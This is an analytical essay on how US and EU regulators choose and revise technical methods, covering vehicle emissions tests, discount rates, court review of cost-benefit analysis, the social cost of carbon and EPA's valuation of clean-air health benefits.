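The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with records from about a million cars. In 2001, new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015, the gap had grown to about 42%. Carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to fuel use, and the organisation estimated that a typical driver spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied.

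The test hardly changed between those years, so its gentle driving cannot explain why the gap grew so much. Manufacturers had become better at getting low emissions figures from it. In 2009 the EU set carbon dioxide targets for each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for missing them, and many governments taxed cars according to the official figures. Manufacturers could legally choose favourable tyres and begin the test with a fully charged battery. They also fitted systems that switch off the engine when a car stops, which saved more fuel in the test than on most real journeys.

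The harm to health came from nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines produce in large amounts. The EU cut its limit for new diesel cars from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.08 grams in 2014. On the road, early cars approved under the 2014 limit emitted about 0.56 grams, seven times that limit and more than even the 2000 limit allowed. Researchers led by the Norwegian Meteorological Institute estimated in 2017 that diesel cars and vans exceeding their limits caused nearly 5,000 early deaths a year in Europe.

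Some of this was fraud. In September 2015 the US EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and turned on full emission controls only during it. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The software could recognise the test because the test was predictable, and the Federal Reserve feared that predictability would make its stress tests open to similar gaming.

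The case is weaker evidence against statutory methods than it first appears, because the European Commission could change the driving cycle without new primary legislation, as it can for chemical test methods. A 2007 EU law required the Commission to keep the cycle under review and to adapt it if it no longer reflected real driving. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, but the replacement tests applied only from September 2017, and at first only to new models. A European Parliament inquiry blamed the Commission and national governments for the delay.

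The EU replaced the old cycle with a longer and faster laboratory test, and added a road test in which equipment on the car measures its exhaust. During a transition, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road and still pass. The new laboratory test has also started to become less representative of real driving. In Germany, the gap between laboratory and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022.

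US fuel-economy law offers a more direct comparison, because Congress fixed the test for one purpose and left it more open for another. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 makes manufacturers meet average fuel-economy standards. EPA must check passenger cars against these standards using the procedures it used for 1975 models, or procedures that give comparable results. It has had more freedom over the figures on window stickers. It lowered them in 1984 to reflect real driving, and revised the method again in 2006 after Congress told it to. The same car therefore has two official figures, and the one on the sticker is commonly more than 20% lower.

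Keeping the old test does, however, prevent EPA from making a standard stricter or weaker by changing the test instead of the number in the standard. Congress can also make up for a test that overstates mileage by requiring more miles per gallon. Even if a test poorly reflects real driving, it can still compare one year's cars consistently with the next.

### Agencies that kept old methods

Circular A-4 kept the same discount rates from 2003 to 2023, although the White House could have revised them at any time. The circular had based its 3% rate on the inflation-adjusted return on government debt over the previous 30 years. That return then fell. In January 2017 the president's Council of Economic Advisers argued that the rate should be no higher than 2%, but the White House did not adopt 2% until 2023. At 3%, a benefit due in 50 years counted for nearly 40% less than at 2%.

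Telling agencies to recalculate the 30-year average every few years could have prevented much of this delay. Congress could also write such a formula into law, where it would usually stay current longer than a fixed number.

EPA was slow to revise its cancer guidelines as well. It adopted general assumptions about carcinogens in interim guidelines in 1976 and replaced those guidelines with fuller ones in 1986. In 1994 a National Research Council committee told EPA to explain the scientific and policy basis for its default assumptions, and to say when assessors should depart from them. EPA proposed new guidelines in 1996. They were still unfinished when Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001), in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, urged the new Bush administration to reconsider the defaults. EPA completed the guidelines in 2005.

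Barnard and Morgan were lawyers at a large firm, and McClellan had led a research institute funded by the chemical industry. They objected in particular that the defaults' cautious assumptions multiply. If three steps in an assessment each overstate the risk threefold, the final estimate is 27 times too high, and an official who sees only the result may not realise it. Others would defend that caution, but the dates are documented.

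The delay was partly because the experts disagreed. The 1994 committee could not agree on principles for choosing defaults, or even on whether to recommend any. Habit may also contribute. GAO found in 2001 that agencies often justified an assumption by citing their earlier assessments, as well as science or policy.

EPA's delay did less harm than you would expect from the dates, because the agency used the draft guidelines in some decisions before it finished them. It could not have done this if a statute had fixed its methods. An old default can also still be appropriate. For many carcinogens, nobody has shown how they cause cancer, so EPA still assumes they have no safe dose.

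### How much these cases prove

The table compares the delays, each measured from the first strong evidence against the method or, for drugs, from an early alternative. Choosing the starting date takes some judgment, and a different choice could change a delay by several years.

| Method | Who could change it | Evidence or alternative | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney clause for pesticides | Congress | 1987 | 1996 | 9 years |
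| Animal-test wording for drugs | Congress | 2010 | 2022 | 12 years |
| US fuel-economy test for manufacturers | Congress | 1984 | None | More than 40 years |
| EU driving cycle | European Commission | 2011 | 2017 | 6 years |
| Discount rates in Circular A-4 | White House | 2017 | 2023 | 6 years |
| EPA cancer guidelines | EPA | 1994 | 2005 | 11 years |

Where they made a change, Congress took nine to 12 years and the executive bodies took six to 11. That difference is too small to mean much with so few cases. The longest delay involved a statute, and Congress has also left the Delaney clause in force for colours. Agencies can be slow too, but they can start using a better method before they finish revising the official one.

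These cases are also a poor sample. The Delaney clause is famous because it is extreme. *The Role of Congress in Risk Management* (Green, 1986) observes that Congress usually sets a standard for an agency to apply and seldom bans something outright. A statutory method that works well produces few lawsuits and little commentary. The tenfold margin for children, for example, has been in place since 1996 without a comparable conflict with the science, probably because it allows exceptions.

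Very general laws can last much longer. Hutt describes an English law of 1266 against selling food "not wholesome for Man's Body", which remained in force, with amendments, until 1844. It specified no method, so inspectors could use whatever tests they had. For most of that time they had little more than sight, smell and taste, and they missed much adulterated food. A law that leaves the method open can avoid becoming outdated, but it may achieve little until someone develops a good method.

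Slow agencies may also be undercounted. A court had to rule on the Delaney clause before EPA would apply it fully, and the ruling made the problem public. When an agency leaves its guidance unchanged, there is often no decision to challenge. A fair test would start with a full list of methods, some fixed by statute and some chosen by agencies, and measure how long each stayed in use after most experts had rejected it.

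The cases are more useful as evidence about how to write a fixed method. The Delaney clause caused trouble because it had no general exception for new evidence and its reach depended on laboratory techniques that were improving quickly. The tenfold margin has an exception, and better laboratory equipment does not make it stricter. The European driving cycle had an update procedure but no deadline for using it, and manufacturers had years to learn to pass a test that never varied.

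## Whether statutory requirements improve agencies' analysis

Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, tested whether statutory requirements and court review lead agencies to analyse their rules more carefully. They read 33 federal appeals court decisions reviewing an agency's economic analysis, and they compared the wording of statutes with the quality of the analysis behind 130 major rules. In general, courts reviewed the analysis most closely, and agencies analysed most thoroughly, where Congress had listed the costs and benefits to consider. But the finding about agencies rests almost entirely on one department's rules for appliances and other equipment. When courts enforce analytical requirements, they can also stop an agency from regulating at all, as happened with asbestos.

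### How closely courts look

Bull and Ellig sorted the court cases by the wording of the statute and rated each court's review as detailed, intermediate or minimal. In two cases the statute told the agency which option to choose, such as the "least burdensome" one. In five it listed particular costs or benefits. The review was detailed in five of these seven cases. In 1985, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington spent dozens of pages on energy-efficiency standards for eight kinds of appliance. It criticised the Department of Energy for, among other things, using a 10% discount rate without justifying it.

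A statutory list of factors does not guarantee such scrutiny. In 2013 the same court upheld a rule under the Commodity Exchange Act after finding that the regulator had addressed the five factors listed in the Act. It also held that the regulator did not have to quantify the rule's effects, because Congress says so explicitly when it wants numbers.

In 23 of the 33 cases, the statute only told the agency to consider costs or benefits, or to ensure its rule was feasible. Bull and Ellig pair cases with similar statutory wording to show that courts treated these requirements very differently. When truck drivers challenged a ban on radar detectors, the court was satisfied that the government had done "some type" of cost-benefit analysis. In a case about a water heater standard, the court said that overriding an unfavourable cost-benefit analysis would need "a very careful justification". It rejected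 the standard, largely because the Department of Energy had relied on a computer model and had not shown that a real water heater could comply. In a third case, the court upheld a rule despite a company's evidence that it would cost 350 times what EPA had estimated.

In a study of 38 decisions, Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi found that judges follow the statute's guidance on analysis and are inconsistent when there is none. According to Carrigan, Ellig and Xie's *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (2024), Cecot and Viscusi also found that judges mostly check whether an agency has left out a whole category of costs or benefits. In an earlier set of cases, Bull and Ellig found that courts rejected 57% of challenges to agencies' analyses. When courts upheld a challenge, they said slightly more often that the agency had regulated too little than that it had regulated too much.

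### Three rulings on fuel economy

A series of disputes over fuel-economy standards for cars shows that vague statutory wording can have unpredictable effects. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 set a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon but let the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) change it to the "maximum feasible" level, taking into account technological feasibility and economic practicability. The agency lowered the standard for 1987 to 1989 and left it at 27.5 for 1990.

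The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argued that the agency should have gone lower. It said that strict standards lead manufacturers to build smaller cars, in which people are more likely to die in a crash. Three panels of judges from the appeals court in Washington considered this argument under the same statute:

- In 1990 the first panel upheld the standards for 1987 to 1989. It accepted the agency's evidence that road deaths had fallen even as many manufacturers made smaller cars.
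- In 1992 another panel rejected the standard for 1990 and accused the agency of "statistical legerdemain". The agency had argued that other safety improvements would make up for smaller cars. The judges replied that a lower standard might have made people safer still.
- In 1995 a third panel upheld the 1990 standard after the agency had gathered more evidence. It criticised the agency's treatment of one study, but noted that no manufacturer had said it would build fewer large cars or charge more for them.

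The agency had explained the 1990 standard less carefully than the earlier ones, so the panels were not judging identical analyses. Bull and Ellig still think the second panel applied a stricter test. They also point out that judges in such cases seldom ask whether a rule would ruin the industry, which is what economic feasibility normally means. Instead, the judges weigh costs against benefits, as closely or loosely as they choose.

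### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. A court reviewing a fuel-economy standard would decide for itself what "economically practicable" means, and a new president's officials could not then easily adopt a different meaning.

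After the decision, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices only for whether they are arbitrary or capricious. Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, and the Court said that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" may do this. Past rulings that relied on the old practice remain in force.

*Loper Bright* would therefore not have settled the argument about small cars, which was about evidence rather than the meaning of a word. Bull and Ellig left out cases that turned only on interpreting a statute, so they found inconsistency in a kind of review that remains largely unchanged. The same distinction applies to quality standards. A judge now decides whether "best available science" requires an agency to use unpublished data, for instance, but the agency still decides which of two published studies is more convincing, as long as its reasons are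 sound.

### The scores of 130 rules

The second half of the study examines whether agencies respond to the wording too. It uses scores from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University where Ellig worked. Trained evaluators there scored the analysis behind all 130 major rules that executive agencies proposed from 2008 to 2013, excluding rules that only spent or raised money. They rated each analysis from 0 (no relevant content) to 5 (reasonably complete) on six criteria. Four criteria covered the analysis of the problem the rule was meant to solve, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. The other two covered how well the agency explained its use of the analysis and the part net benefits played in its decision.

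These scores measure how complete an analysis was, not whether its estimates proved right or the rule did any good. The study also has no category for statutes that fix a number, such as a discount rate.

The table gives the average scores that Bull and Ellig report. Some rules appear in more than one row because their statutes combine several kinds of wording.

| What the statute says | Rules | Problem | Alternatives | Benefits | Costs | Use explained | Net benefits |
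|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists costs and benefits | 16 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Consider costs and benefits | 21 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Economically feasible | 13 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Technologically feasible | 38 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Do not consider costs | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| None of these, and no earlier court review | 75 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

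Rules issued under a statute that lists factors scored 1.3 points higher on costs than rules in the bottom row, and more than 2 points higher on the use of the analysis. A general duty to consider costs and benefits was associated with smaller gains on benefits and costs, and with no gain on alternatives.

The five rules in the "do not consider costs" row are EPA's national air-quality standards. On the four criteria for the analysis itself, they average a combined 13.2 points out of 20, slightly more than the 12.8 for listed factors and well above the 9.9 in the bottom row. Five rules is a very small sample, but it shows that an agency can produce a fairly complete economic analysis even when its statute forbids it to act on part of the result. EPA employs many economists, and the president's executive order requires the analysis anyway.

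Bull and Ellig then estimated the effect of each kind of wording separately, controlling for differences between agencies and more than 20 other features of a rule, such as its deadline and the number of public comments. Brackets mark results that are not statistically significant at the 95% level.

| What the statute says | Problem | Alternatives | Benefits | Costs | Use explained | Net benefits |
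|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists costs and benefits | (−2.71) | 22.39 | 12.99 | 20.41 | 22.23 | 28.57 |
| Consider costs and benefits | (−0.53) | 2.03 | (0.47) | (0.33) | 2.66 | 2.35 |
| Economically feasible | −1.10 | (0.45) | (0.43) | 1.47 | (0.25) | (0.94) |
| Technologically feasible | (0.61) | −3.21 | (0.81) | −1.21 | (−2.76) | −3.25 |
| Do not consider costs | 4.04 | (0.27) | 3.07 | −2.74 | −3.88 | −1.22 |

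Each figure is a change in the logarithm of the odds of a higher score. The 2.03 for alternatives means that a duty to consider costs and benefits multiplied those odds by about 7.6, which would raise a 50% chance of a higher score to about 88%. Bull and Ellig themselves rely only on whether a figure differs from zero, because their method cannot convert it into points on the scale.

### One statute and one department

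The figures for listed factors are far too large to take literally. The figure of 20.41 for costs would multiply the odds of a higher score by more than 700 million. This is probably because all 16 rules in this group are energy-efficiency standards that the Department of Energy issued under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. The Act lists seven factors for these standards, including the effect on manufacturers and consumers, the savings in running costs, and any loss of performance or competition.

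To allow for differences between agencies, the model compares each agency's rules with one another. For the Department of Energy, this means comparing 16 rules with the department's only other rule in the sample. Bull and Ellig recognized this problem and repeated the calculation without adjusting for agency. The results for listed factors remained statistically significant, although less clearly so for costs. But that version compares the Department of Energy with every other agency, so it cannot show whether the statute or the department explains the results.

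There are several other reasons why the department might score well. It repeatedly sets the same kind of standard, for products whose price and energy use are fairly easy to measure. Carrigan and colleagues note that it also follows a highly structured process, set out in 1996, that involves manufacturers and other interested groups throughout. The appeals court had also criticized its analysis in detail in 1985. These factors apply to all 16 rules, so the data cannot separate their effect from that of the Act's wording.

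The low score for analysis of the problem is better evidence that the wording matters. The Act does not require the department to show that consumers are making a mistake that a standard would correct. The department usually assumes that buyers give too little weight to future energy savings, and its rules averaged 1.6 points on this criterion, against 2.3 in the bottom row of the first table. If better economists alone explained the department's high scores, its rules should have scored well here too. But the difference is not statistically significant once the model includes every control.

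The air-quality standards provide similar evidence, and the comparison is fairer because EPA also issued rules under other statutes. When the law barred EPA from considering costs, the agency analysed costs less thoroughly than usual, but analysed the problem and the benefits more thoroughly. Agencies seem to put their effort where the statute directs it, so a legislature that lists the analyses it requires should expect less work on any it leaves out.

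### Earlier lawsuits and the SEC

Court review could explain some of these results. An appeals court had already reviewed the agency's analysis of a similar rule for every rule under listed factors, and for 18 of the 21 under a general duty to consider costs and benefits. Bull and Ellig tried to separate the effect of court review from that of the statutory requirements. Where a court had reviewed a similar rule, the odds of a higher score were about six times as great for the analysis of benefits and about four times as great for the analysis of costs. The link was stronger where the earlier review had been detailed.

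After Bull and Ellig controlled for any earlier court review, the general duty no longer had a statistically significant link with any of the six scores. The duty and earlier court review nearly always occurred together, so their effects could hardly be separated. Bull and Ellig acknowledge that correlation need not mean causation, and that courts and agencies may be responding to the statute independently.

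In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the court struck down an SEC rule that would have made companies include shareholders' own board candidates in the voting materials they send out. The court said the SEC had ignored what companies would spend on opposing these candidates, and had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it estimated benefits but rarely when it estimated costs.

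Those are errors of logic that any reader could check. But the judges also decided that the SEC had relied on weak studies and wrongly dismissed stronger ones, which is closer to choosing the evidence themselves. Many scholars think the court went too far. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner put this case and the asbestos decision in an "anti-canon" of widely disliked rulings, although they defend both.

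The SEC never reissued the rule on board candidates, but its analysis of later rules improved. In 2012 its staff wrote guidance on how to analyse the economic effects of rules. Ellig found that within a few years the SEC had caught up with the average executive agency in both its reasoning and its use of numbers, though it still had much room to improve. The SEC had been required to consider efficiency since 1996, but that requirement had not been enough to bring about the improvement without the defeats in court.

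In *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig and Fike suggest ways to improve analysis besides legislation and lawsuits. They think agencies might do better if they sought comments before drafting major rules and held formal hearings on important ones. They also suggest giving the White House office that reviews rules more staff and a larger role.

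### Analysis and the risk of losing in court

Agencies have more reason to analyse well if good analysis helps them win in court. Of the rules that Mercatus had scored, Carrigan and colleagues followed 126 after agencies finalised them. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of these rules, or 18%.

The quality of an agency's analysis had no clear effect on its own on the risk that a court would overturn part of a rule. It mattered only when the agency had explained how it used the analysis, which agencies did for 53 of the 126 rules. Among these, each extra point on the 20-point quality scale was associated with a drop of 3.7 percentage points in that risk. Moving from an average analysis to a fairly good one, about 2.8 points higher, lowered the risk by about 10.5 percentage points. Explaining the use of a very poor analysis, scoring five or less, raised the risk.

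An agency with a weak analysis has an incentive to do the required work but leave it out of the reasons for its decision. A statute can remove that option by requiring the agency to base its decision on the analysis. But Carrigan and colleagues found no solid evidence that good analysis protected rules more under statutes that require agencies to consider economic factors than under other statutes.

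This result is tentative because the model has only 23 overturned rules and about 20 other characteristics, so a few cases could change it. Courts may also have overturned some rules for reasons unrelated to economics. The Department of Energy's efficiency standards may again have a large influence on the result, because they combined high scores with full explanations and the department had consulted many of the groups that might otherwise have sued.

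Officials' accounts fit the finding, however. Ellig interviewed 25 senior officials, including 15 economists. They generally thought a good analysis helps an agency win a lawsuit, but most did not think it prevents one, because people sue over rules that are expensive or controversial.

### Asbestos and the chemicals law

EPA spent ten years preparing its 1989 asbestos rule, which would have phased out most products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit applied the "least burdensome" test in the Toxic Substances Control Act and held that EPA could not impose a ban, the most burdensome option, without first showing that milder measures would fail.

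The judges also objected that EPA had discounted the costs of the ban but not its benefits. EPA had counted the lives the ban would save only up to 2000, and had used lives saved after that, which it had not counted, to justify high costs. For some products, the cost was more than $70 million per life saved, which the court did not consider reasonable. A legislature that requires an agency to find the least burdensome option may therefore leave a court to decide how to compare the options.

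The court sent the rule back for more analysis, but EPA gave up on the ban. Parts of the rule survived, including a prohibition on new uses of asbestos. Before the ruling, EPA had used this section of the Act to restrict five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It added none in the next 25 years. The statute may not have been the only reason, since EPA could have repeated the analysis but chose to spend its time on other laws. American industry's use of asbestos fell sharply without a ban, partly because injured workers were suing manufacturers.

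Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It still has to consider costs and benefits when it chooses how to control the risk, but it no longer has to prove that every milder measure would fail. Cecot reports that the chemical industry wanted a federal law that would override inconsistent state rules. Many legislators blamed the cost-benefit requirement for the slow progress. Rob Woodall, a Republican, called it "far too high a bar to meet" when protecting children.

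In March 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies were still importing. The new wording made this easier, but so did the deadlines for evaluating chemicals that Congress set in the same law. Nobody can say how much EPA would have done under the new wording alone.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has worked both with and without a strict duty to analyse. In 1981 Congress required it to weigh the costs and benefits of each safety rule and to choose the least burdensome rule that would adequately reduce the risk. The commission also had to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if the standard would work and most companies would follow it. Robert Adler, a commissioner from 2009 to 2021, counted fewer than a dozen safety rules made under these procedures in their first three decades.

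In 2008, after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress exempted rules on cribs and other products for small children from the cost-benefit findings normally required of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It also ordered the commission to issue at least two of these rules every six months. In a 2019 article cited by Carrigan and colleagues, Deborah Aiken found that the commission then stopped doing cost-benefit analysis because it believed this would let it issue rules faster.

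The president's executive order did not require the commission, an independent agency, to do this analysis, and the commission stopped when the law allowed it to. This is good evidence that it had been doing the analysis because of the statute. The case is weaker evidence that analysis had been delaying safety rules. The commission had also lost much of its budget and staff in the early 1980s, and its duty to prefer voluntary standards would have limited the number of rules anyway. After 2008 it had deadlines to meet and could often turn an existing voluntary standard into a rule, which is quick.

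### Whether analysis slows rulemaking

Legal scholars call it "ossification" when rulemaking slows as analytical demands and the risk of losing in court grow. The histories of asbestos and consumer products fit this description, as does the aftermath of the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene. In *False Certainty*, Winters cites research that the decision raised the amount of evidence OSHA needed for a standard and so reduced the number of standards. EPA, which was working on its own benzene emission limits, spent much of the 1980s disputing internally what counted as a significant risk. A judge eventually criticised the delay and ordered the agency to finish the limits. Winters shares Justice Marshall's worry that demands for numbers can delay protection.

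Studies of rulemaking as a whole have not found the same pattern. Jason and Susan Yackee examined the number and speed of federal rules over several decades and found little sign of the expected slowdown. Carrigan and colleagues suggest this may be because careful analysis takes time at first but saves time later if it prevents a defeat in court.

Another explanation is that counts of rules include many minor ones that need little analysis, so a fall in the number of major rules could go unnoticed. The counts also omit rules that an agency never proposed. After 1991 EPA issued many rules under its other statutes, so a count of all its rules would not show that it had stopped restricting chemicals under this one.

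## How methods shift when agencies and presidents choose them, and whether legislatures do better

Presidents and agencies choose most of the analytical methods behind US regulation. If science determined those methods, they would change when new evidence appeared, not when a new party took office. New research has changed some important estimates since 2010, but the largest changes since 2017 came with changes of president, and several were not based on new research. Bills in Congress on the same subjects have been just as partisan, though few became law.

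### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts project population, economic output and emissions over the next few centuries, and use a climate model to predict the warming. They then estimate the damage each year to things such as health, crops and coastal property. Finally, they repeat the calculation with one more tonne of carbon dioxide and discount the extra damage in each year to a present value.

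In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had acted arbitrarily by giving avoided emissions no value in its fuel-economy standards for light trucks. Agencies then used different figures until 2010, when an interagency working group under President Obama agreed on a common set. The table gives the main figure for a tonne emitted in 2020, converted to 2020 dollars.

| Year | President | Figure per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted | What changed |
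|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | $32 | 3% | Worldwide | First common figure |
| 2013 | Obama | $53 | 3% | Worldwide | New versions of the models |
| 2016 | Obama | $51 | 3% | Worldwide | Small corrections |
| 2017 | Trump | $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% | US only | Scope and discount rate |
| 2021 | Biden | $51 | 3% | Worldwide | Return to the 2016 figure |
| 2023 | Biden | $190 | 2% | Worldwide | New damage studies and a lower rate |
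| 2025 | Trump | None | None | None | Order to stop using the estimate |

The 2013 increase is the clearest case of new research changing the figure. The working group kept the same discount rate and worldwide scope, and reran the calculation with updated versions of the same three models. The updates included, for example, better modeling of sea-level rise.

The 2017 cut came from changes in method, not from new research on climate damage. President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the 2003 edition of Circular A-4. EPA kept the three models but counted only damage inside the United States, which reduced the figure from about $51 to $7. Using a 7% discount rate reduced it to $1. Both choices had a basis in the circular, which tells agencies to concentrate on effects on people in the United States and to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The working group had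 departed from the circular on both points.

Evidence alone cannot settle whether regulators should count damage abroad. American companies and consumers pay for American rules, which is a reason to count only American benefits. But if every country did the same, they would all cut emissions too little. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, spread equally over ten countries, and costs $10 to avoid. A country that counts only its own $5 share would not spend the $10. If all ten countries avoided a tonne each, every country would pay $10 and gain $50. The case for counting worldwide damage therefore depends partly on whether other countries will respond by cutting their own emissions.

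The 2023 increase came from both new research and a lower discount rate. In January 2017 the National Academies had recommended rebuilding the calculation, but GAO reported in 2020 that no federal body was responsible for carrying this out. EPA rebuilt it under President Biden, using newer studies of deaths from heat, crop losses and other damage. At a 2.5% discount rate, the old models gave $76 a tonne and the new ones $120, so the new research raised the figure by about 60%. The rest of the increase from $51 to $190 came from lowering the main rate from 3% to 2%, which more than doubled the figure. A fall in returns on government debt supported lowering the rate, although economists disagreed about how far.

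On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again. In his order, he called the estimate politicised, poorly grounded in science and without foundation in legislation. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it, and said few if any statutes would. The administration offered no new estimate, so the change was not a correction based on better research.

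### The revision and return of Circular A-4

The Biden White House's April 2023 draft revision of Circular A-4 replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a default of 1.7%. It also recommended counting effects outside the United States in some cases and encouraged agencies to give more weight to effects on poorer people. Under the draft's suggested weights, a dollar gained by someone with half the median income would count as about $2.64, and a dollar gained by someone with twice the median income as about 38 cents.

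The White House received 4,492 comments on its proposed changes to Circular A-4, but only 185 were unique and substantive, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). It also commissioned a peer review, and some reviewers objected strongly. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, argued that agencies should base their main estimate on unweighted market values and on effects within the United States, and show the weighted results separately. A single weighted total could hide from officials how large a rule's overall gains were and who received them. Blomquist also wanted agencies to include discount rates of 3% or more, because many people face such rates. Several former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis sent a letter questioning the proposed changes. Another reviewer later summarised the reviewers' advice in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed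 Updates to Circular A-4*, whose subtitle calls it "an ignored consensus".

The White House responded on one point by raising the draft's discount rate to 2%, but it kept the weights and the worldwide view, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* explains. Lowering the rate was the part of the revision with the best evidence behind it. Some opponents of regulation also supported dropping the 7% rate, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, although it disliked the proposed replacement. The income weights were more of a value choice, because research can help estimate how much less an extra dollar matters to a rich person, but it cannot settle whether a regulator should act on the difference.

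The new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). President Trump ordered the edition withdrawn 30 days later, on January 31, 2025.

The withdrawal discarded the whole revision, including the parts that reviewers had praised, without a comparable public review. Robinson points out that in 2023 the White House had also revised its guidance on federal spending, using similar methods, and had not withdrawn that guidance when she wrote. If the administration had rejected the methods on their merits, it would presumably have withdrawn both. Spending guidance attracts much less attention and drew only 50 comments in 2023.

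As of December 2026, agencies still use the 2003 edition. The White House uses only a 7% discount rate for its accounts under a 2025 order that tells agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. OIRA, the office that reviews rules, argues in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* that this favours neither costs nor savings, since either may come first. The accounts leave out benefits such as better health, so the rate affects them less than it would a full cost-benefit analysis.

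### The health benefits of cleaner air

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which had made up most of the measured benefits of many air pollution rules. It made the change in a gas turbine rule that limits nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants.

EPA (2026) said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to a shortcut that multiplies each ton of pollution by an average national benefit, because the real benefit depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. It also said pollution's effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and that it might be right to treat exposure below the national air-quality standards separately. EPA promised to have any new methods peer reviewed, and said it would report only the change in emissions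 until it had more confidence in the modelling.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had been publishing ranges and testing its assumptions for decades. In the 2000s it asked outside experts how uncertain the link between particle pollution and deaths was, and used their answers in dozens of analyses. National Academies committees and EPA's own scientific advisers repeatedly supported the methods. Hubbell has a stake in the dispute because he once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits, but the reviews are publicly documented.

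They also reject the idea that the national standard marks the point where harm stops. EPA chooses a standard partly by deciding where the evidence is strongest, and most experts it consulted thought that particles increase the risk of death even at low concentrations. EPA has a point about uncertainty, since in 2024 it acknowledged doubts about the size of the effect below 8 micrograms per cubic metre, but uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. Suppose a rule costs $60 million and would prevent between 10 and 40 deaths. If analysts value each prevented death at $10 million, the benefit is between $100 million and $400 million, which exceeds the cost even at the low end. If they publish only the cost, the rule looks like a loss of $60 million.

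EPA did not apply the same caution to costs. In the turbine analysis, it predicted that the rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate. That estimate depended on a forecast of gas prices, fuel savings over 30 years and an assumption that companies would build two to four large, efficient turbines in each five-year period. EPA also lacked data on the cost of some pollution controls, so it used the cost of a different technology instead.

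The omission matters most when the rule is compared with the stricter draft that EPA proposed in 2024. The draft would have cut nitrogen oxides by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, while the final rule will cut them by up to about 300, according to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*. EPA's analysis of the draft estimated the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports. The final analysis showed what companies would save, but not the value of the health benefits that the weaker rule gave up.

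An EPA spokeswoman told NPR that the agency was still considering health benefits and had only stopped assigning them a dollar value. But *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, says an emissions figure "tells us almost nothing about health impacts" because the effects depend on who breathes the pollution. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), a critical account, reports that by August 2026 EPA had extended the approach to more pollutants and to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products. The agency had also stopped estimating how many deaths and illnesses its rules would prevent.

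In March 2026, environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Five environmental groups also asked EPA to reconsider the rule. EDF, one of the five, says they argued that the rule differed so much from the proposal that the public had no real chance to comment.

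No statute clearly tells EPA how to value these benefits, which makes the challengers' case harder. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that EPA must consider both costs and benefits, but that the law does not say how (quoted by the law firm Bracewell, 2026). The challengers can still argue that EPA acted arbitrarily by ignoring an important part of the problem when it had established tools for measuring it.

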